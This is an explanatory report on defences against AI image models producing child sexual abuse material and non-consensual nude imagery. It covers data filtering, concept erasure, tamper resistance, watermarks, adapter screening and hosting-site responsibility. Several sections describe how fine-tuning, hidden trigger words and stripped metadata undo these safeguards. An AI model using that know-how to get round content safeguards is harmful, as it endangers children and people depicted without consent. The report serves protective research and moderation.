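Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, ran the most thorough public test of removing pictures of children from training data. Developers can't check billions of pictures by hand, so the researchers first compared more than 20 automated detection methods. The best found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a sample of about 10,000, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

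A filter that misses 6% of the pictures of children still leaves many in a large training set. The researchers filtered two training sets with this method and estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller set of 2.3 million and 519,000 in the larger set of 34 million. In a set of billions, millions would remain.

The team then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both sets, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1. They couldn't lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, which also requires a model to combine two concepts. Human raters judged the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

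1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. The filtered models needed 12 attempts on the smaller set and 9 on the larger one. Twelve attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per picture, so filtering made the task harder but still far from difficult. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be more than seven years older on average, usually in their mid-teens. That is not an adequate safeguard against CSAM, which includes sexual images of teenagers under 18.

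Further training can restore abilities that a developer has removed. In this experiment it took 16 minutes on one professional graphics card. Afterwards, one filtered model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the other needed no extra attempts. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers taught the models to depict a particular child, using child actors who became famous after the training sets were collected. For real-person adapters, this is the most important result, because a private person's face was probably never in the training data.

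Better detectors wouldn't fix this, because fine-tuning can teach a model a concept that its original training data never contained. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that didn't exist when the model was trained. They couldn't get the original model to draw the character from any description. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses, as requested.

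Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". "No protection" slightly overstates the evidence, because glasses are a much simpler addition than sexual content and the study's models were small by commercial standards. The team also filtered out children, whereas Black Forest Labs filters out nudity. If a developer filtered out both, an offender would have to restore both, but nothing in the results suggests that this would take days rather than an hour or so. Africa and colleagues also treat data curation as a safeguard that harmful fine-tuning can undo.

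Filtering also makes models less useful to people who would not misuse them. The method removed about 27% of the pictures in each training set. Models trained on the rest of the larger set had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and tended to respond to "woman" and "mother" with images that looked like paintings instead of photographs. Mothers also looked older. A second filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others. A model that couldn't draw children would be no use for picture books or family advertising, just as one that can't draw nudity is a poor tool for life drawing or medical illustration.

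### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Retraining a large model to remove one concept is expensive. Concept erasure instead makes a limited change to an existing model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced the method that many later researchers use as a baseline, which builds on the noise estimates that diffusion models make.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ*, and trains a second copy, with weights θ. For a noisy picture x_t at step t, the frozen model makes two estimates of the noise, one with no prompt and one with a prompt c that names the unwanted concept. The difference between them is what the concept contributes. The developer then sets a target that goes the opposite way:

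target = ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

Here η controls how hard to push. Training makes the average of

‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − target‖²

as small as possible, so that the second copy gives the target estimate whenever it receives the prompt c. Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen model estimates 0.50 without a prompt and 0.62 with the prompt "nudity". The concept adds 0.12. With η set to 1, the target is 0.38, and the new model will steer away from nudity by as much as the old one steered towards it.

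The method needs only the words for the concept, not example pictures. This is a big practical advantage for child safety because developers don't have to handle illegal images. They can also choose which weights to change. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains that the original method adjusts only the cross-attention layers to remove something tied to particular words, such as an artist's style, and adjusts the other layers to remove something like nudity, which can appear without anyone asking for it.

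Newer erasure methods do well on ordinary prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) proposes CeFlune, which raised the average erasure score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 14.17% to 96.83%. The model's CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell slightly, from 25.75 to 24.57. A rival method reached 100% erasure, but its CLIP score dropped to 14.07, so it had damaged much of the rest of the model. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, CeFlune again reached 96.83% with little loss.

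A model can get a good CLIP score even if erasing one concept has damaged its ability to draw closely related ones. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), researchers usually test general quality on everyday scenes that have little to do with the erased concept, so they overlook this damage. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticizes the original method for ignoring related concepts when it removes one. A model with nudity erased might still draw a bus well but fail at swimwear or a classical statue.

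It is also hard to know whether a concept has been removed from a model. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) calls this a fundamental challenge for the field. Its main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and its tests on SDXL and FLUX.1 covered only nudity. This suggests that much of the research on erasure concerns models several generations old.

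Black Forest Labs has published the most relevant figures for a current commercial release. Cinder tried about 3,800 prompts on the five FLUX.2 models and on competitors' open models. Some were text requests for NCII or CSAM, others asked the model to alter a supplied picture, and people judged the results. Black Forest Labs' suppression training cut successful attempts by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models.

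The small klein models did best in the tests, which is reassuring because they are the easiest to run at home and two of them have the loosest licence. But Black Forest Labs paid for the tests and published a summary of them, and after a 77% cut, 23 of every 100 attempts that used to succeed still do. The company acknowledges that the tests didn't measure resistance to fine-tuning or adapters. It expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than other companies', which may be true, but nobody has shown it.

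Erasure also works only for people whose likeness the model has already learned. A developer can erase a film star's name so that the model no longer draws that face on request. But if a woman was not in the training data, there is nothing to erase, and an adapter can add her likeness later. Removing nudity from the model would protect her more than removing any list of names.

### Civitai's use of erasure

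Civitai uses a kind of erasure called a semi-permeable membrane, or SPM. It is a small add-on, similar to a LoRA, that blocks one concept and is meant to leave others unchanged. An SPM for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up 1.7 MB. According to Civitai's documentation, the company trains separate SPMs for different concepts, merges them into one, and applies it in its own generator.

When Civitai announced the technology in April 2024, it said that an SPM could disable a model's ability to generate CSAM. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), the first of Thorn's progress reports, noted that Civitai applied SPMs only in hosted generation and didn't require similar protection in the models people downloaded from the site. Anyone who downloaded a model got the ordinary version, so in practice the SPM, like the filters on Civitai's servers, restricted only what people generated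 on the site.

Civitai has said it wants to extend the protection to downloads. By the time of Portnoff and Simpson's report, it had done so for one series of models and was running tests for the rest of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. It had removed 282 models that could produce child sexual abuse or exploitation material, and put 15 back after adding safeguards. In the meantime, it restricted some other models to its own generator, a simpler solution because people can use the models without receiving the weights.

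### Training weights to resist fine-tuning

Since fine-tuning can undo both filtering and erasure, some researchers try to make the fine-tuning itself fail, an approach they call immunization. The developer usually starts with a model from which it has already erased the unwanted concept, then simulates an attacker who tries to teach it again. After each simulated attempt, the developer adjusts the released weights to make the next attempt less effective. A second training objective preserves the model's other abilities.

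*GIFT* (2025) applied this idea to image models and tested it on objects, art styles and sexual content. It reported that the model resisted fine-tuning better than with plain concept erasure or IMMA, an earlier immunization method, and could still draw safe subjects. It also reported that earlier defences had either damaged the model's pictures or failed against determined fine-tuning.

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four immunization methods, three of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the "harmful" ability was imitating one of five artists. The methods worked against the attacker their designers had simulated, but the protection weakened substantially against attackers who behaved differently. In many cases the immunized model relearned the style nearly as well as an ordinary one, and sometimes it learned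 at least as fast.

This is the best evidence so far on immunization, and it is discouraging. But Li and colleagues didn't test GIFT, and imitating Van Gogh is a different task from restoring nudity to a model trained on little of it. Some methods may hold up better against the second task. A developer who wants to rely on one should have to show that it does, using testers who are free to try approaches its designers didn't plan for.

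Immunization could also hurt the people open models are for. Li and colleagues say a good method must preserve the model's existing abilities, block the harmful adaptation, and leave people free to fine-tune for unrelated purposes. The third requirement deserves more attention. If immunizing a model against nudity also prevents an illustrator from teaching it her own style, she will use a different model.

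### What "tamper-resistant" should mean

"Tamper-resistant" is most useful as a term for a safeguard that increases, by a stated amount, the resources a stated kind of adversary needs to restore an ability. If the term meant impossible to tamper with, no open model would qualify, because no developer can prove that nobody will ever restore an ability to weights that are already public.

Creţu and colleagues offer a way to write this down. They would call a model secure against a particular adversary if

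t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, Q is the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success, and t_max is a period the developer considers long enough. They give 20 years as an example. A hosted service can protect itself by making Q very large. For open weights, nearly all the protection has to come from t₁, and the researchers think developers should aim for an effort comparable to training a model from scratch. In their own experiments, t₁ was 16 minutes for general fine-tuning and 36 minutes for teaching the model a particular child.

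A useful claim about a safeguard would specify the time, hardware, skill and data needed to undo it, and how much harder it makes legitimate fine-tuning. Other people can test a claim like "A hobbyist with one gaming card needs at least 20 hours to restore nudity, while training a style adapter still takes an hour", whereas "robust to misuse" is too vague to test.

Even a safeguard well short of 20 years could help, depending on who is trying to get past it. Suppose 1,000 people want to make an abusive adapter. Of these, 950 are casual users who would each spend at most three hours on it, and 50 are determined enough to spend 200 hours.

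| Time needed | Casual users who go ahead | Determined users who go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 950 | 50 |
| 20 hours | 0 | 50 |
| 300 hours | 0 | 0 |

Raising the time required from 1 hour to 20 stops 95% of these people but none of the determined ones. Whether that is a success depends on the harm. The casual group probably includes many people who would make a fake nude of a classmate if it were easy, so a 20-hour barrier could prevent a lot of NCII, unless those people used a nudify app instead. The barrier would do much less against CSAM offenders, whom Creţu and colleagues describe as highly motivated, already willing to break the law and likely to pool their efforts.

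The calculation also assumes that everyone works alone. If one of the 50 determined users shares the finished file and the 950 casual users download it, those 20 hours come to little more than a minute per downloader, and the tamper resistance will have achieved almost nothing. So the value of a tamper-resistant model depends heavily on how hard it is to find files that other people have made.

### Watermarks carried by the weights

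A watermark is a faint pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can read. It may help others work out where an image came from, though it doesn't stop anyone from making the image. If a separate program adds the pattern after the picture is finished, a user can leave that program out, just as with a filter. Developers can avoid this by training the decoder, the network that turns the finished grid into pixels, to put the pattern into every picture it makes.

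The pattern can encode a string of bits. If the mark has 48 bits and an unmarked photograph gives the detector 48 random bits, the chance that all of them match is 1 in 2⁴⁸, or about 1 in 281 trillion. But compressing or cropping a marked picture will corrupt some bits, so the detector has to tolerate errors. If it accepts any picture with at least 40 matching bits, the chance of a false match rises to about 1 in 600,000. It would then wrongly flag roughly 1,650 out of a billion unmarked photographs.

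A watermark could help police sort AI-generated CSAM from photographs, but a false match might lead them to set aside a photograph of a child who needs rescuing. Even a correct match doesn't rule out a real victim, since offenders also make AI images of real children.

A watermark normally identifies the model, not the person who used it. A developer with a gated download could give each recipient a slightly different mark, but if a recipient re-uploaded their copy, every picture anyone made with it would carry that recipient's mark. Innocent users might also object to a hidden code linking their pictures to their names. The mark lasts only until someone changes the part of the model that produces it, and users can do that on their own computers.

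In practice, companies have relied more on metadata, a written record attached to the image file. Invoke adds it to every picture from its hosted service and its free software. Black Forest Labs adds it to pictures from its hosted services, but for its open-weight models it links to the metadata standard and leaves other developers to implement it. Portnoff points out that someone who wants to misuse an image can strip the metadata.

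### Models already in circulation

These safeguards apply only to copies of models that include them. Changes Black Forest Labs makes to FLUX.2 don't affect copies of SDXL on people's computers, and the 15 models that Civitai restored with new protections are still unprotected on the computers of people who downloaded them earlier. Africa and colleagues found that 4% of the adapters in their survey that named a base model, or about 2,500 files on one site, were for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

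Older models also limit what a new safeguard can achieve. If the new model takes 20 hours to misuse and an old one takes one hour, anyone satisfied with the old model's pictures still needs only an hour.

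## How to tell what an adapter was made for

Unprotected base models will stay in circulation, so it is important for hosting sites to recognise an abusive adapter when someone uploads it. This is harder than recognising an abusive picture, because a moderator who opens an adapter sees only numbers.

Screening an adapter can mean finding out what pictures the maker trained it on, what it can produce, or what the maker wanted it for. Suppose someone trains an adapter on thirty ordinary portraits of a colleague. The portraits are harmless, but the adapter can help produce fake nudes of her, whether the maker wanted those or a birthday card. An adapter trained on child sexual abuse images is a simpler case, because the training images alone are enough to condemn it.

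### What the uploader discloses

When an adapter comes from someone's home computer, a hosting site has only the file, the model card and whatever the training software recorded.

Only 21% of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed had a detailed training record. Whether an adapter had one depended mainly on the maker's software, so a missing record isn't suspicious in itself. The researchers searched these roughly 13,200 records for signs that a maker had hidden a subject behind an obscure trigger word, and only 22 files showed the full pattern. The practice may be rare, or the people who do it may not leave such records.

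Training settings don't help much either. A team led by Vinith Suriyakumar at MIT, working with Thorn, compared ordinary and adult sexual adapters for SDXL on Civitai. The median sexual adapter had 590 training images and the median ordinary one had 360. But the middle half of the sexual adapters had 220 to 1,260 images and the middle half of the ordinary ones had 202 to 1,482, so the number of images is almost no help in telling which kind a particular file is.

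Uploaders can also edit the training records. An incriminating record is therefore better evidence than an innocent one, since few people would falsely label their own file as abusive.

Descriptions are still the best evidence of what a maker wanted. Invoke told Portnoff and Simpson that it can't reliably distinguish a model built to "nudify" people from one that merely can, because it doesn't see how the provider advertised the model. Civitai has titles and descriptions, which its moderators periodically search for nudifying tools. It had removed 19 such services by April 2025.

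### Recognising known files

Once moderators have confirmed that a file is abusive, a site can use its hash to block other copies. Civitai learns about abusive models from user reports, verifies them and adds them to an internal list. It rejects new uploads that match the list and checks its existing collection every day. By April 2025 it had removed 258 models optimised for AI-generated CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one, according to company figures in Portnoff and Simpson's report. Invoke uses a list from Thorn in both its hosted service and its free software. Nobody had tried to upload a listed file to the hosted service.

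Hash matching takes little computation and almost never gives a false alarm, because two different files very rarely share a hash. But Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that these hashes detect exact replicas but not files with minor modifications. They want researchers to develop hashes for models that tolerate small changes, as PhotoDNA does for photographs. Even those hashes would detect only files related to one that somebody has already found.

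### Generating test images

The obvious way to learn what an adapter can produce is to load it and generate images. Civitai told Portnoff and Simpson that it had looked into running models on a fixed set of prompts and having software check the results, but didn't have enough hardware to do this for the whole site.

If testing an adapter means generating 100 pictures at nine seconds each, one graphics card would take 15 minutes per adapter. Testing 100,000 adapters would take it roughly 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. A hundred cards could finish in about ten days, but a large company could afford them more easily than a community site could.

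The results also depend on the prompts. Testers who don't know an adapter's trigger word may see nothing unusual, so harmless pictures don't prove that the adapter is harmless. An unusual picture is more informative, especially when testing for a likeness. A site that suspects an adapter depicts a real woman can check by generating a passport-style photo and doesn't need to generate a nude.

When moderators suspect that an adapter was made for CSAM, in many places they can't lawfully test it by generating images, so they have to screen it another way. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reported that generating such material is illegal in the United States and many other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* noted that federal law doesn't protect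 American companies or researchers who want to test whether a model can produce it.

### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar's team developed a method for this purpose called Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution of the random noise it uses. It works as follows:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Give the model a grid of random noise, with an empty prompt.
3. Run the denoising network and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates, at a few chosen layers.
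4. Repeat this with fresh noise and average the recordings.
5. Give the averages to a classifier, a small program that has learned from labelled examples to sort adapters into ordinary, adult sexual and CSAM.

The process stops before the decoder turns anything into pixels, so no picture appears.

The average in the fourth step is

Ψ(Δ) = (1/m) × [H(Δ, z₁) + H(Δ, z₂) + … + H(Δ, z_m)]

where Δ stands for the adapter's changes to the weights, z₁ to z_m are the grids of noise, and H is the set of activations recorded for each grid. Any single grid pushes the model towards one particular picture. Averaging over many grids removes most of these accidents and leaves the adapter's general effect on the model. The method assumes that an adapter changes the model's calculations in a characteristic way even when nobody asks for its subject.

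For the main test, the researchers took about 1,000 ordinary and adult sexual adapters from Civitai. They got access to 126 adapters specialised for CSAM through organisations authorised to hold them, and never handled abuse images themselves. They trained a separate classifier for each base model and tested it on adapters held out from training.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Lowest true detection rate consistent with this | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Adult sexual adapters flagged |
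|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | 85% | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| SDXL | 34 | All | 92% | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74 | All | 96% | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The team's paper reports a false-alarm rate for ordinary adapters of under 1% on the two Stable Diffusion models (in a caption) and 4.21% on FLUX (in the text). The FLUX result is odd, because one would expect the classifier to confuse CSAM with adult pornography more often than with ordinary subjects. The team used 512 grids of noise for each Stable Diffusion model but only four for FLUX, because of its size and the security restrictions on the CSAM adapters. Averages over so few grids are less reliable, which may explain some of the false alarms.

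Zewe described the method as 100 percent accurate in identifying adapters made for CSAM. The 100 percent figure is the method's recall, the share of CSAM adapters that it caught. The share of flagged adapters that were made for CSAM can be far lower.

Perfect recall on a small sample also doesn't prove that a detector catches every CSAM adapter. If it catches each one with probability r, it catches all n in the sample with probability rⁿ. A detector that catches only 85% of adapters would therefore have about a 5% chance of catching all 18, which was the Stable Diffusion 1.5 result. The fourth column of the table applies the same 5% standard to each model. The true uncertainty is larger if several adapters came from the same maker, and the researchers withheld such details for security reasons.

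The CSAM adapters also came from different sources than the ordinary ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise makers' habits. The team tested for this in a separate experiment, using adapters it had trained on several ordinary and adult sexual datasets. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, Gaussian probing easily separated ordinary from sexual datasets but could hardly tell apart two datasets of the same kind, as expected if it responds to content. For SDXL, it also picked up differences between datasets of the same kind.

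Some of the flagged adult adapters may have been flagged correctly. The researchers suspect that a few makers included CSAM in their training pictures, and recommend checking those adapters further.

To train a classifier for a new base model in the same way, researchers need labelled CSAM adapters made for that model. They can get these only after offenders have made some and the authorities have found them, so the newest models would have the weakest protection just after release.

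### A fingerprint from the weights

Africa and colleagues avoid this problem by training their classifier only on innocent adapters. They also don't need to run the image model, because they calculate a fingerprint directly from the adapter's two matrices, B and A.

Any matrix, including the product BA, can be split into a sum of simple terms, from strongest to weakest:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

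Each term pushes the output in the direction u, with strength σ, when the input resembles the pattern v. The fingerprint is u₁, the leading left singular vector, which is the direction of the adapter's strongest push.

The direction is useful because it reflects what an adapter adds to a picture, not how strongly it adds it. For example, if BA has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), it pushes the output in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5, in proportion to the first input number. Doubling every number in BA doubles the strength to 10 but leaves the direction, and therefore the fingerprint, unchanged.

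For each Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter, the researchers took the vector u₁ from each of 16 matrices in the cross-attention layers and joined these vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers. They then trained simple classifiers on the lists. An ordinary processor can do all of this.

The most relevant test used 300 adapters trained on computer-generated faces of adults, youths or children. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of the target group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a wider test with 957 adapters and seven types of subject, including faces, birds, scenes and textures, the average AUROC was 0.976.

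AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks files, not how often its decisions are right. When the classifier had to choose one of the seven subjects, its accuracy averaged 76% across them. Most of its errors came from confusing similar categories, such as birds and natural scenes.

The fingerprint seems to reflect what an adapter depicts. The researchers varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random, and couldn't recover any of them from the fingerprint better than chance. When they trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's estimate that an adapter depicted children rose steadily with the share of child faces. In another test, they taught adapters a person's age only in connection with a special trigger word. The AUROC for identifying adapters that depicted children was still 0.96.

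Performance fell when the adapters' training pictures came from an unfamiliar source. A classifier trained to recognise bird adapters from one photo collection reached an AUROC of only 0.77 or 0.85 on bird adapters from another, depending on which collection it had learned from. When trained on both, it reached 0.957. Adapters on a hosting site are made from thousands of people's pictures, so the lower figures are probably closer to how the method would perform there.

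The researchers also ran the age classifier on 627 adapters of unrelated subjects, such as objects and land cover, and it made no confident classifications. They consider this a good result, because a screening tool shouldn't flag a landscape adapter as a child. The classifier's confidence was equally low for 100 adapters of people from outside the age collection. This is less reassuring, because those people must all have looked some age, and a tool that recognises age in general should have been fairly confident about many of them. Its confidence might be just as low for an adapter of a real child.

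A bigger gap is that none of the adapters involved sexual content. A good age classifier would flag both an illustrator's picture-book adapter and an abusive one, so a site would also need to detect sexual content. Africa and colleagues suggest training detectors on innocent stand-ins for each part of a harmful combination, but they haven't shown that this works on adapters that combine children with sexual content. Gaussian probing, by contrast, has been tested on real CSAM adapters.

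The researchers compared the two methods on their innocent adapters. The fingerprint did better on age, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.967, while Gaussian probing did slightly better across the seven subjects, with 0.986 against 0.976. However, their version of Gaussian probing recorded only one layer, and Suriyakumar's team got better results from several, so the comparison may slightly understate how well Gaussian probing works. Using both methods together raised the seven-subject AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995, which suggests that they make somewhat different mistakes.

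### Searching for an undisclosed subject

Both methods sort adapters into categories chosen in advance. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, from October 2026, describes SCOPE, a method for cases where a moderator has no idea what an adapter depicts.

SCOPE begins with the v vectors, the input patterns to which the adapter responds most strongly. It runs words through the model's text encoder to find ones that match these patterns, then combines the best words into prompts and improves them over 100 rounds. This first stage generates no pictures. In the second stage, SCOPE generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter. It chooses a prompt whose pictures are consistent, resemble those from the other shortlisted prompts, and differ from what the base model generates alone. The moderator gets this prompt and the pictures.

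The winning prompts are often close to gibberish. For an adapter of the video game character Chun-Li, the prompt was a string of half-words that repeated her name several times. The pictures these prompts produce are usually much clearer. The study measured their distance from the adapter's true subject, where 0 is a perfect match and anything up to 0.3 counts as a match. SCOPE averaged 0.114 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 0.078 for real people. The best competing method that also had no hints averaged 0.383. In a comparison of adapters of real and invented people, replacing readable trigger words with meaningless ones raised SCOPE's average from 0.129 to 0.252.

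SCOPE could help with files like the celebrity adapters that volunteers moved to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". But it looks for one dominant subject, so it may miss a second. The researchers tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, both older models, and only on adapters loaded one at a time. They warn that failing to find a hidden subject is not evidence that an adapter is benign. They intend the results for human review, not automatic enforcement.

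SCOPE's second stage makes it unsuitable for suspected CSAM adapters. A site might stop after the first stage and read the prompt it produces. Without the second stage, the average distance rose only from 0.114 to 0.130, so most of the useful information is already in the prompt. However, the researchers confirmed this by generating images from the prompts, and a moderator who couldn't do that might not understand a string of half-words.

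A woman who finds a suspicious file could help a site check it by supplying photographs of herself. PAIA, an earlier method that the same study used for comparison, uses example pictures to check whether an adapter has learned a particular subject. In the study's test, PAIA identified every true match, and 91.1% of its positive results were correct. Half the test cases were true matches, so these figures imply that PAIA wrongly reported a match in nearly 10% of the others. That may be accurate enough for checking one reported file, but a site that searched 100,000 adapters for her face would get almost 10,000 false matches.

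### When nearly every upload is innocent

When very few adapters are made for CSAM, most of those a detector flags can be innocent. Suppose people upload 100,000 adapters, 10 of which were made for CSAM. A detector catches all 10 but wrongly flags 4.21% of the rest, the rate Suriyakumar's team reported for ordinary FLUX adapters. It would flag 99,990 × 0.0421, or about 4,210, innocent adapters. Only 10 of its roughly 4,220 flags would be correct, or about 1 in 420.

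In general, the share of flags that are correct is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of uploads that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on how f compares with π, and even a perfect r makes little difference.

Nobody knows the true π, but Civitai's figures give a rough idea. The 258 CSAM models it removed were about 0.11% of the roughly 231,000 adapters and checkpoints on the site in January 2025, or about 110 in every 100,000. Civitai found them through user reports, so it may have missed others. A site with stricter rules or a different audience could have a far lower rate.

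| CSAM adapters per 100,000 uploads | False-positive rate | Innocent files flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.21% | 4,210 | 1 in 422 |
| 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 110 | 4.21% | 4,205 | 1 in 39 |
| 110 | 1% | 999 | 1 in 10 |

In every row, most flagged files are false positives. Automatically deleting every flagged file would remove thousands of people's work, and reporting every uploader to the police would accuse thousands of innocent people of a very serious crime.

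A small team of human reviewers could handle even 4,220 flags. Civitai gained its 221,304 adapters in a little over two years, so 100,000 uploads would be about a year's worth at that average pace, and 4,220 flags a year is about 12 a day. Without screening, the same team would have to find 10 files among 100,000. Gaussian probing could therefore be very useful for deciding which files people should review first, even if more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

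To judge what an adapter was made for, reviewers can read the model card and any captions in the file, look at the sample pictures, and check what else the uploader has posted. They can't settle the question by generating pictures with the adapter. The site can hold the adapter back until the review is finished, which delays an innocent uploader by a day or two but keeps anyone from downloading an abusive file before then. Holding back only the flagged files would leave about 96% of uploads unaffected.

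A second automated test would reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose it catches nine of the ten harmful files and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first test's, only 42 of the 4,210 innocent files would still be flagged, and about one flag in six would be correct, but one CSAM adapter would be missed. Real tests would probably share some mistakes, such as misclassifying youthful-looking cartoon characters, which would leave more than 42 innocent files flagged. The fingerprint could be one of the two tests, since it seems to make different mistakes from Gaussian probing, but somebody first needs to measure its errors on real uploads.

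### Adapters in combination

A site can screen each adapter correctly and still host two that are harmful when combined, such as one that reproduces a woman's face and one that adds nudity to any picture.

Testing adapter combinations in advance isn't realistic, because Civitai's 221,304 adapters could form about 24.5 billion pairs. Many of these pairs wouldn't work, since the adapters need different base models, but people also combine three or more. A site that runs a generator has a much easier task because it knows which adapters a user has chosen and can refuse the request or check the picture.

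Merged checkpoints have no separate B and A. If a site knows exactly which base model the maker started from, it can subtract the original weights from the new ones to recover the total change, but that change may include several adapters and other fine-tuning. Africa and colleagues gave each of their test adapters a single subject, and say that adapters on real sites may involve stacking or repeated fine-tuning.

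### No comparable test for consent

For real-person adapters, the crucial fact is whether the person consented, and the file doesn't contain it, so no improvement in Gaussian probing or fingerprints will reveal it. An adapter of an actor who licenses her likeness and an adapter of a woman who has never heard of it could be trained with the same kind of photographs, captions and settings, and the resulting weights would look alike.

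Even recognising a real person takes outside information. SCOPE can show a moderator a face, but the moderator still has to work out whose it is, which is easy for a film star and usually impossible for a private person. A site could compare the face with a large database of photographs, but then it would have to collect biometric information on many people who have never used the site. It could instead search only for people who have asked for protection, which would require less data but leave out anyone who doesn't know that such adapters exist.

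Evidence of consent has to come from the person depicted, preferably before training. Metaphysic told Portnoff and Simpson that its contracts require film studios to get consent from the people in the footage, covering both the data and anything derived from it. A hobby site could ask uploaders for a signed statement and a live video of the person giving permission. Uploaders could forge these too, and many people who had agreed wouldn't want to hand over identity documents to a site known for pornography.

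## What a hosting site should be responsible for

A hosting site can't tell by scanning an adapter whether the person depicted gave permission, so the site's responsibility should depend largely on what else it knows and what it does with the file. Some sites only store files, while others also recommend them to visitors, pay the people who made them, or run them on their own servers.

Gorwa and Veale call sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai "model marketplaces" and treat them as intermediaries. A marketplace controls how visible a model is and how easily people can use it, even if it doesn't make the model or decide what people do with it. One of their cases is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on more than 130 million 4chan posts and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. Visitors could download it or try it in the browser. Hugging Face's chief executive,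 Clément Delangue, at first offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version. Researchers could still have downloaded the model, but people without the skills to run it would have lost access. Hugging Face later blocked the model completely.

### Storing, recommending, paying and running

Delangue's offer separated two things a host does, storing a model and running it. Civitai's history adds two more.

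| Role | What the site can learn | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a file | Its name, description, uploader and any complaints | Delete it, or reject copies of files it knows |
| Recommending it | What visitors search for, and what its own rankings promote | Rank it lower, or leave it out of search results |
| Paying its maker | What the buyer asked for, and who gets the money | Refuse the job or withhold payment |
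| Running it | Every prompt, input picture and result | Refuse a request, block a picture or close an account |

GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, has argued that storing files gives it too little control. In 2025 it wrote to Australia's online safety regulator that, because it didn't run models, it "would not be in a position to detect misuse of a model" (eSafety, 2026). In the same letters, it also argued from file size, since GitHub blocks files over 100 MiB and said few people used its separate system for larger ones.

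GitHub's size limit keeps out most base models, but an adapter of a few megabytes fits easily. The regulator asked what GitHub did once it learned that people had used a model to make child sexual abuse material, and gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example because a copy was still on the site. GitHub is right that it can't see what people do with a downloaded file, but it could remove that copy without watching anyone's prompts. Under its rules in *Synthetic media and AI tools*, GitHub already judges whether a project is designed for abuse by looking at things like its configuration and marketing.

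A storage host may know very little about what it hosts until someone complains. A moderator has no reason to suspect a page titled "Test model" until, for example, a journalist sends a list of links.

A site chooses which files to recommend, even when software makes that choice thousands of times a day. Shortly before Civitai banned models of real people, it still hosted them but made them harder to find, 404 Media reported. A site can reasonably make a file harder to find on much weaker evidence than it would need to delete it, because if the site is mistaken, an innocent maker would lose some visitors rather than the file's only public source.

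A site that handles payment for custom adapters has a written request before each adapter is made. If a buyer posts photographs of a woman who is not a public figure and offers a prize for an adapter of her, a moderator can stop the job without analysing any weights. Civitai now holds the buyer's money until the buyer accepts the work, so it has another chance to intervene before releasing the payment.

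A site has the most control when it runs a model itself, but it still has to use that control well. After an investigation by journalists, Civitai set its generator to reject prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that the filter worked for two very famous singers but not for some other celebrities. A list of names will always omit most people, so a site also needs to check the generated images. A host's suppliers can have some control too. OctoML, which supplied computing for the generator, ended its business with Civitai.

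### Rules on consent, real people and minors

At the end of 2023, Gorwa and Veale described model marketplaces as regulating themselves in "a sort of regulatory vacuum". Since then, Australia has applied specific duties to them, and payment companies have forced Civitai to change its rules. Hosts also now run far more of the models they store than they did then.

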